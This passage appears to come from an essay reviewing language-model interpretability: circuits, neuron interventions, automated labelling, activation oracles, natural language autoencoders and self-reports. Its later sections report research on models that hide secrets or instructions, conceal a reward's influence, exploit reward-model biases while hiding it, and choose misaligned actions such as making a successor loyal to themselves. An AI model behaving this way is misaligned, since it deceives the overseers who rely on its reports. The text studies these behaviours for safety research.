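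In all but the smallest Pythia model, pairs of circuits agreed on 78% to 93% of examples. Most of these circuits were accurate enough to agree often by chance, so this is weaker evidence of a shared mechanism than it appears. The transfer tests are better evidence, and running them on circuits from different settings, after discarding circuits that do the task badly, would help show how much of the disagreement Mahale found is real.

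### Twelve neurons and the Lion King

Some explanations name a group of neurons instead of a circuit. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) asked how much of such a group a model needs. Yavuz gave the model the question "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?", to which the right answer is Scar. When Yavuz replaced the activations of 12 neurons with their activations when the model is asked who the main character is, the model's preference switched to Simba.

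Yavuz tried questions of this kind on small models from three families, Qwen, Llama and Gemma. Replacing the chosen neurons changed the preferred answer in 28 of 32 cases, while replacing 12 random neurons never did. Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each chosen group. For the Lion King question, four neurons were enough in Qwen, eight in Llama and seven in Gemma.

Two subsets with no neuron in common could each change the answer in 3 of the 10 cases in Qwen where the whole group worked, in 7 of 10 in Llama and in 7 of 8 in Gemma. The neurons' effects roughly add up, which may be enough to explain this result without supposing that the models have rival mechanisms.

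Suppose that a model scores Scar 3 points above Simba and that replacing any one of the 12 neurons reduces this gap by 0.55 points. Replacing any six reduces it by 3.3, so we can divide the neurons into two halves that each change the answer. If the gap is 5 points, we need to replace ten neurons, and any two sets of ten must overlap. Consistent with this, Yavuz found non-overlapping subsets in 13 of 15 cases where the model was less confident, but in only 4 of 13 where it was more confident. This pattern is tentative because Yavuz chose the dividing line between more and less confident cases after looking at some of the results.

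The separate subsets may therefore be parts of a single mechanism. But an analyst who says that "these 12 neurons" produce the answer is still claiming too much if four of them are enough to produce it.

In another of Yavuz's experiments, two types of intervention on the same neurons suggested different explanations. A smaller Qwen model answered questions about capital cities, such as choosing between Paris and Stockholm. Setting 12 neurons to zero reduced its preference for the right answer by 27%, so an analyst might conclude that they carry information about the city. But replacing their activations with those from other questions had almost no effect. The neurons were about equally active whatever the city was, so the model needed them to be active but apparently did not use them to tell the cities apart.

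### Stating the question first

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes a way to make such choices explicit. Its title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. A standard analysis of the time found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because it did not correct for the large number of tests. Methods that find convincing explanations in networks with random weights make a similar mistake.

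On this proposal, an explanation is a surrogate model, a simpler model that answers questions about the network in its place. The analyst has to specify three things:

- **The questions**, and how much weight each one gets. They may include questions about interventions, such as what the network would do if someone forced a neuron to be active.
- **The admissible explanations**, such as circuits or linear probes.
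- **The measure of error**, which determines how wrong an answer is.

If μ stands for the weighted questions and D for the measure of error, the score of an explanation e is its average error:

L(e) = average over μ of D(network's answer, e's answer)

Once an analyst has fixed all three ingredients, the best explanation is the admissible one with the lowest score, and finding it is what the paper calls an "objective inference problem". Two analysts who fix the same ingredients but disagree about the score cannot both be right, whatever their interests.

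The paper illustrates this with a very simple network. Its only input is 0 or 1. The neurons A and B both copy the input, and the output is 1 if either of them is 1. The admissible explanations are circuits that contain A, B, both or neither:

| Circuit | Ordinary inputs | Input is 0 and someone forces A to 1 | Input is 0 and someone forces B to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Wrong when the input is 1 | Wrong | Wrong |
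| Only A | Right | Right | Wrong |
| Only B | Right | Wrong | Right |
| A and B | Right | Right | Right |

If the analyst asks only about ordinary inputs, three circuits have a perfect score. Choosing the simplest does not narrow them to one, because A and B are exactly alike. If the analyst also asks about the interventions, only the circuit with both neurons still has a perfect score. Adding questions can rule out explanations with a perfect score but can never add new ones. The interventions to try are easy to see in this example, but finding the right ones is an unsolved problem in a large network, where one pathway may take over from another only in certain contexts.

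Under this framework, some of the disagreement that Mahale found can be read as analysts answering different questions. The way an analyst switches off a connection is part of the question, the size limit is part of what counts as admissible, and the scoring method is the measure of error. Results from analysts who make different choices conflict only if the analysts leave out these conditions and just say that the behaviour is in the early layers. That is a real risk in a regulatory document, which is supposed to describe how the system works, not how it looks under one set of settings.

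Specifying the task does not guarantee a single answer. Méloux and colleagues fixed the behaviour, the allowed circuits and the criteria, and still found thousands of explanations tied with perfect scores. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting all such explanations, or describing what they have in common, instead of choosing one arbitrarily.

The framework limits the interpreter's influence only after the choices have been made. Suppose a bank wants to show that its network ignores applicants' addresses. It could ask only about applicants whose outcome would be the same wherever they lived. An explanation that leaves out addresses would then get a perfect score. The framework does not prevent an analyst from choosing a task that favours a particular explanation, as the paper admits. Analysts only have to report the choice, so that a regulator could notice the missing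 questions and ask them.

Some of these choices are hard to notice because they come with the software. In *Onto-Epistemological Analysis of AI Explanations*, Mattioli, Petersen and colleagues (2025) argue that small technical changes to a method can reflect quite different assumptions about what an explanation is.

### Does an explanation have to be unique?

Méloux and colleagues consider the view that an explanation of a network doesn't have to be unique as long as it helps people predict or control the network. They point out that the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics describe the world in different terms but make identical predictions. Physicists use whichever is more convenient.

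This is reasonable for prediction. If the bank only wants to know which applicants its network will reject, any accurate explanation is enough. It is riskier for control, because an engineer who disables one circuit needs to know whether another can replace it. Chen and colleagues found three connections in GPT-2 that could each do the naming task alone with 87% accuracy. Removing any one of them from the full model left its accuracy above 99%, so an engineer who tested them one at a time would have concluded that none of them mattered. But removing any two reduced accuracy to about 31%.

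But people usually need the answer to a particular question rather than a unique explanation of everything a network does, and explanations that differ in other ways may give the same answer. In all 24 readings of the XOR circuit, one neuron in the first layer computes NAND and the other computes NOR. The readings differ on which neuron does which, but that doesn't matter to someone who only wants to know what the first layer computes. Similarly, a regulator could ask whether the bank's network uses addresses according to every explanation that meets the criteria. If the explanations differ on this, the regulator should ask for an experiment that would distinguish between them.

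Mahale proposes a less strict rule: a company lists all the defensible settings and files a claim only if a large enough share of them support it. Only 41% of the settings supported the most common statement about GPT-2, well short of 80%, the lowest threshold Mahale considered. The right threshold depends partly on how much harm a false claim could do.

A weakness of the rule is that the share depends on which settings are on the list and how many of them produce a result. Mahale gave four scoring methods equal places in the plan, but one of them accounted for 52% of the circuits that survived. A company could raise the share for a convenient claim by listing many variants of the settings that support it. It would be safer for someone else to draw up the list before anyone knows the results.

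## What happens when language models interpret language models?

One of the sparse autoencoders that Heap and colleagues studied had 262,144 latents, far too many for people to label by hand. Researchers therefore have language models write the labels, a practice called automated interpretability. The interpreter is then also a neural network, and it learned its words and much of its information about AI from human writing.

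Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, introduced the method at OpenAI. They used GPT-4 to label the neurons of GPT-2, an older and much smaller model, in three steps:

- GPT-4 reads passages along with the neuron's activation at each word, and writes a short label.
- GPT-4 then gets only the label and some new text, and predicts how active the neuron will be at each word.
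- A program compares the predictions with the real activations.

Suppose the new text is "The cat and the dog slept", and the neuron's activations are 0, 9, 0, 0, 3 and 0. GPT-4 might predict 0, 10, 0, 0, 10 and 0 from the label "pets", and 0, 10, 0, 0, 0 and 0 from the label "cats". The usual score is the correlation between predicted and real activations, which is 1 if they rise and fall in exact proportion. Here "pets" scores 0.85 and "cats" scores 0.94, even though "cats" misses the neuron's response to "dog".

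*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) applied two harder tests to GPT-4's labels for neurons. The first checked whether a neuron was active for all the texts that fit its label and for no others. The second checked whether the neuron played a causal role in how the network handled the concept. Even the labels with the highest confidence had high error rates, and the neurons they described played little or no causal role.

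### Changing the explainer and changing the examples

The method is still standard, although researchers now apply it mostly to the latents of sparse autoencoders. To find out what the scores depend on, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, changed one part of the procedure at a time. In one of their tests, a model has to use the label to pick out the passages that activate a latent. They measured how well each latent kept its score after a change, where 1 means perfectly and 0 means not at all:

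| What they changed | Pythia model | Apertus model |
|---|---|---|
| The wording of the label | 0.82 | 0.93 |
| The model that wrote the label | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| The source of the text | 0.15 | 0.41 |
| The random sample of text | 0.18 | 0.07 |

Replacing the explainer made much less difference than drawing another sample of text. On three of the four scores, the ten best latents in one sample overlapped with the ten best in another about as much as chance would predict, or less. Average scores hardly changed, so a researcher who looked only at averages would not have noticed that the best latents differed between samples.

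This is a case of selection, since the result depends on which examples the explainer sees. But knowing which random sample a researcher drew doesn't help us understand the latent, in the way that knowing the critical speed chosen for traffic waves helps us understand what that result means. The remedy is to use more samples. It may also help to let the explainer look for its own counterexamples, as the AI agent in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) does before it revises a label.

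### From activations to sentences

A label describes one part of a network across many texts, while newer methods describe the network's state at one point in one text. An activation oracle is a language model that takes another model's activations as input and answers questions about them. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), Karvonen, Chua and colleagues trained oracles on about a million examples. In each example, the oracle had to answer a question about the instructions the other model had received, answer a yes-or-no question such as whether a film review was positive, or give the words just before or after the ones the activations came from.

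Karvonen and colleagues then tried the oracles on models that other researchers had trained to keep secrets. One set of models gave hints about a secret word without writing it. An oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method of looking inside the model. Another model followed hidden instructions, which an oracle identified 59% of the time, compared with 52% for the best earlier method.

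Oracles also give made-up answers. Karvonen and colleagues report that their oracles were often wrong and usually gave an answer even when they had little information. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, changed the training to reduce made-up and vague answers, which made oracles much nicer to use but only slightly more capable. An oracle's stated confidence may also be unreliable. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) found cases in which activations contained signs of uncertainty that the stated confidence did not reflect. According to *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026), fine-tuning can also leave an oracle unable to detect particular concepts.

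To train an oracle, researchers need questions whose answers they already know. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, found a way around this at Anthropic. They trained two copies of a model together. One copy, the verbaliser, turns an activation into a few short paragraphs. The other, the reconstructor, has to recover the activation from the paragraphs alone. Training rewards the pair for a close match, which the researchers report as:

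variance explained = 1 − (average squared error ÷ average squared error from always guessing the mean activation)

Their autoencoders reached 0.6 to 0.8. The verbaliser's sentences have already been useful. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian, and the sentences mentioned Russian well before the answer began. This made the researchers suspect faulty training data. They searched for it and found examples in which the question had been translated into English but the answer was still in the original language.

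### Checking for invented content

Many of the sentences the verbaliser writes are false. For Opus 4.6, *How robust are natural language autoencoders?* reports that 64% of claims about the theme of a text are plausible, compared with 28% of claims about people or things in it and 24% of claims about details. For a passage about a royal dynasty, for example, the verbaliser may name a king the passage does not mention.

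Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for ways to spot false claims. Claims that recurred at several neighbouring words were more likely to be true. Deleting a true claim usually harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but this effect was too noisy to settle individual cases. To check whether the two models had developed a private code, they also paraphrased the sentences or translated them into French. The reconstruction got only slightly worse, so the reconstructor was mostly using the sentences' meaning.

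The researchers could identify false claims about the text by checking them against the text, but they had no such check for claims about what the model was computing, which is what people most want to know. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) gets closer to one by building stories and marketplace scenes from templates, so the researchers know exactly what each activation can contain.

Another check is to edit the verbaliser's text and see whether the model's output changes. In one test, Opus 4.6 was completing a rhyme, and the verbaliser's text at the end of the first line mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse, had the reconstructor turn both versions into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activations. About half the time, the model then rhymed with "mouse" or "house". Replacing the model's activation with the one reconstructed from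 the edited text had no effect. The change in rhyme is good evidence that something in the text corresponded to something the model used, but it doesn't show that the rest of the text was right.

The training objective does little to prevent false sentences. Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a good reconstruction shows only that a sentence contains enough information to identify the activation. If a verbaliser always wrote "cat" for dogs and "dog" for cats, a reconstructor trained alongside it could still recover every activation perfectly.

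An experiment in *How robust are natural language autoencoders?* supports them. Before the main training, both copies practise on summaries written by Claude, because otherwise the verbaliser produces nonsense. The experimenters trained one autoencoder on the Qwen2.5-7B model in the normal way. For another, they told Claude to write false summaries:

| Claude's summaries | Variance explained | Plausible claims after training |
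|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.70 | 7.6% |
| Deliberately false | 0.68 | 0.7% |

The two were almost equally good at reconstruction, although nearly everything one of them produced was false. This may be partly because even the false summaries usually quoted the last word correctly, and the last word seems to carry much of the information the reconstructor needs. Training did remove some of what Claude had contributed. When the experimenters had Claude work a love of Carthage into every summary, nearly all of it disappeared during training, probably because it took up space without helping the reconstructor.

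This was a small model with little training data, and even the normal version was far less accurate than the one for Opus 4.6. But an independent version of the method had a similar problem. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that that version's sentences identified the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, yet simple linear probes classified the same activations better.

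More training does not reliably help. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested whether the sentences reveal hidden knowledge, show that a hint misled the model, or expose something the model fabricated. Every result improved early in training, but some got worse after long training. Changing the objective is more promising. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, reward the verbaliser for sentences that narrow down the whole range of possible activations, not just for sentences that allow one good guess, and report that this limits the growth of invented content.

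### Whose knowledge is in the explanation?

An explainer can also give a correct answer without getting it from the network it is explaining. Suppose a model reads "United States" and an explainer must identify the country's currency from the model's activations. If the explainer answers "dollar", it may have found the currency in the activations, or it may have found only the country's name and recalled the currency from its own training.

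Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested explainers that read activations against a model that saw only the original text and the question. On six kinds of question like the one about currency, the better of two activation readers and the text-only model both averaged 64% with a Llama model. With a Ministral model, the text-only approach did better, at 68% to 61%. Good results on these questions therefore do not show that an explainer has learned anything from a network's activations.

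The researchers then trained models on biographies of invented people, whose favourite foods and sports no explainer could already know. When the facts fitted stereotypes about a person's name, one activation reader got the country of origin right 72% of the time. When the researchers shuffled the facts, this fell to 3%. They also taught the facts only to the explainer and gave it activations from a model that had not learned them. The same kind of reader still gave answers that matched these facts 12% to 45% of the time. Lucky guesses probably account for some of this, because each question had at most ten possible answers. But the explainer seems to have often taken the name from the activations and the facts from its own training.

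Better explainers do get some facts from the activations. Karvonen and colleagues ran a similar test with shuffled facts. Their oracles for openly available models were right about 14% of the time, compared with about 5% for models without the special training. An oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%.

A language model that explains another network can mistakenly attribute its own knowledge to that network. This problem differs from selection, because an interpreter who chooses what to describe can still describe it correctly. Since people can find such misattributions with the right controls, these errors do not show that accounts of networks are inseparable from their interpreters.

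It also matters how similar the explainer is to the network. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, trained several models to describe the internal features of Llama-3.1-8B. One score measures how closely a description of a new feature matched an existing label. The other measures how well descriptions of entire activations predicted what the network responds to. Both are out of 100:

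| Explainer | Match with existing labels | Prediction from entire activations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B itself | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama-3-8B, its predecessor | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 63.9 | 12.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, after training to convert the activations | 74.1 | 33.8 |

The researchers conclude that models have privileged access to their own workings. The table supports a weaker conclusion, because the predecessor did just as well as the model, and the much larger model improved greatly once it had a better way to convert the activations. The advantage seems to come mainly from the interpreter storing information in a format similar to the model's. The existing labels also came from automated interpretability, so a high score in the first column means agreement with another machine.

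### What should we call a feature?

A verbaliser can use only the words it has, and those words have implications. In one test, researchers gave Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491, to be solved with a tool they had rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and did not mention that the tool had returned a different answer. The verbaliser's text for the point where the model gave its answer referred to deception.

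"Deception" is a thick concept, like well-being, and it normally implies an intention to mislead. Because the word did not appear before the answer, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that the model was registering a discrepancy, not planning to deceive anyone. A different method indicated that the model had worked out 491 before it used the tool and relied more on that result than on the tool's. "Mismatch between answer and tool" would have been a more accurate and less alarming label.

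The names given to latents support the claim that values enter accounts of networks, at least through vocabulary. Calling a latent a "deception feature" makes it sound like a reason to withdraw the model, even if the latent is also active when the model processes a detective story. As with well-being, researchers can address this by stating what the word covers, for example that the latent is active when a text contains a statement that contradicts something earlier. Readers can then decide whether "deception" is the right name for it.

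In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025), Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim propose new words for machine concepts. This makes sense if networks divide up the world differently from people. Some of CLIP's neurons respond to things like "a dog or the word 'dog'", for which English has no ordinary word. Labeling such a neuron "dog" hides its response to writing, and that kind of response helps explain why CLIP misclassified an apple with a paper label on it. With a new word, readers would at least be less likely to assume they already know what it means.

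But familiar words let people tell when an explanation is wrong. Anyone who sees a bear among the pictures that activate a "pet" neuron can object to the label, but if it were called "the blicket neuron", someone would first have to explain in familiar words what a blicket is. An auditor also needs to search thousands of explanations for signs of trouble without first learning a new language.

A new word is probably worth coining when a pattern recurs often and existing words describe it badly. Physiologists eventually accepted the word "channel" because independent experiments kept finding what it named. A new word for something in a network should have to pass a similar test, since coining it does not show that the pattern is real. Some patterns may also be hard to put into words at all. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues mention that a model with a hidden trigger for bad behaviour may be unable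 to express the trigger, even though other methods can detect it.

### Models' accounts of themselves

The simplest way to get an explanation from a language model is to ask it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) traces this idea to MYCIN, a medical expert system from the 1970s that could explain its advice by listing the rules it had used to produce it. A language model has no such list, and it generates an explanation of its answer the same way it generates any other text. The explanation may be fluent because the model was trained on many good explanations written by people.

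A model's account of its own answer can fail in two ways: it may not have caused the answer, and it may not describe what did. An account written after the answer cannot have caused it, while one written before can influence the answer, because the model processes its own earlier text as it continues, but may still leave out what mattered most. In one of Anthropic's tests, someone asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, while the model's instructions contained a line of code that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. Without that line it always gave an odd number, so the reward caused the even answers. The shoppers who chose the stockings on the right similarly gave reasons that left out the position.

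*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes experiments testing whether models can ever report on their internal states. Researchers added a pattern associated with a concept to a model's activations and asked whether the model noticed an injected "thought". Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes noticed and correctly named the concept, which in one example was text in capital letters. Other models sometimes did so too, but less often.

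When researchers inject a concept into a model and ask whether it notices one, its reports are better evidence than an ordinary conversation, because the researchers know the right answer. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), they tell the model beforehand that half the trials contain an injection. A model that always reported one would be right half the time, but it would rarely name the right concept by luck. Even a correct report can include invented details. Claude called one injected thought "overly intense", and the researchers suspect that the question prompted it to embellish.

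Other tests compare how well a model predicts its own behaviour with how well an outsider does, and their results conflict. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that models' explanations of their own answers helped tools predict their behaviour more than explanations by other models did, even when the other models were stronger. But in *Would this change your answer?* (2026), after training on examples of both models' behaviour, a Qwen model and a Llama model each predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself. *Understanding AI from the Inside* also cites a finding that models judge the randomness of their own word choices no better than they judge the randomness of other models' choices.

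These results are consistent if a model predicts itself well mainly because it already has the habits it is predicting. Someone who always orders soup can predict their next order without looking inward, and so can a friend who has seen enough of their lunches. Training the outside model on examples gives it the same kind of knowledge as the friend, which would explain why the advantage disappeared. The injection tests show more than this, because a model couldn't identify a newly added concept from habit, but they show it only in some trials and for some concepts.

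A model that explains itself is part of the system it interprets, but it is a participant in the sense that matters here only when its account can affect what it describes. Reasoning written before the answer can change that answer, while an account written afterwards leaves it unchanged.

### When models learn from text about models

People write a great deal about AI, and companies train new models on much of it. If the text mostly describes AI systems that lie and seek power, models might learn to behave that way. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, ran the first controlled test of this idea. They compared four language models, each with 6.9 billion weights, that differed only in what their training text contained about AI:

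- One trained on ordinary web text.
- One trained on the same kind of text after a filter had removed most discussion of AI, along with unflattering portrayals of other intelligent non-humans.
- One trained on ordinary text plus invented documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems behave badly.
- One trained on ordinary text plus a similar number of documents in which AI systems behave well.

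The documents included mock research papers, news articles and science fiction. The researchers then gave each model thousands of situations with two possible actions, one of which they counted as misaligned, meaning that it went against what the developers wanted. In one situation, an AI system designing its successor can make it loyal to the developers' goals or to its own. The invented documents covered situations like those in one set of questions but not those in the other:

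| Training text about AI | Misaligned choices, situations the documents covered | Misaligned choices, other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Bad behaviour added | 51% | 40% |
| Good behaviour added | 9% | 6% |

Text about AI clearly affected the model, and adding good examples helped more than removing bad ones. The good examples also affected situations they did not cover, so the model had not just memorised the answers. Adding bad examples had only a small effect, which did not extend to other situations.

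Companies train models further before releasing them, to make them helpful and safe. After such training, and when told to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on good examples chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. The model trained on bad examples also chose it less often than the ordinary model. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure may make bad behaviour easier to train away, although some other ways of adding the documents had lasting bad effects. An unflattering description does not always make its subject more like the description, as is also true of the people in Hacking's looping effect.

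The experiment measured which of two written options a model chose, not how it acted, and a model can pick the better option because it has learned what an AI assistant is expected to choose. The error bars cover different wordings of the questions but not repeated training runs, so we do not know how much retraining the models would change the results. The models were also much smaller than leading ones. "Misaligned" is partly a value judgement, since someone had to decide that loyalty to the developers was the right choice in each case.

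This experiment is nevertheless the clearest evidence of participation in the study of neural networks, because accounts of AI changed the systems that later learned from them. It does not make explanations of existing networks any less true, since publishing a paper about a finished model does not change its weights. Only later models can learn from the paper. The documents were fiction, so we can't tell from this experiment whether accurate reports about the insides of networks would have a similar effect.

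An explanation of a model's behaviour can lead back to documents the model was trained on. Anthropic researchers trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 on documents about a fictional Oxford study. The study supposedly found 52 biases in the systems that score AI answers during training, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate. Further training taught the model to exploit most of these biases and to hide that it was doing so. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues applied a verbaliser to this model, the verbaliser's text described the chocolate in a recipe as a known bias of such systems and sometimes named the Oxford study. This text helped auditors find out why the model behaved as it did, but it would have misled anyone who took it as evidence that the study was real.
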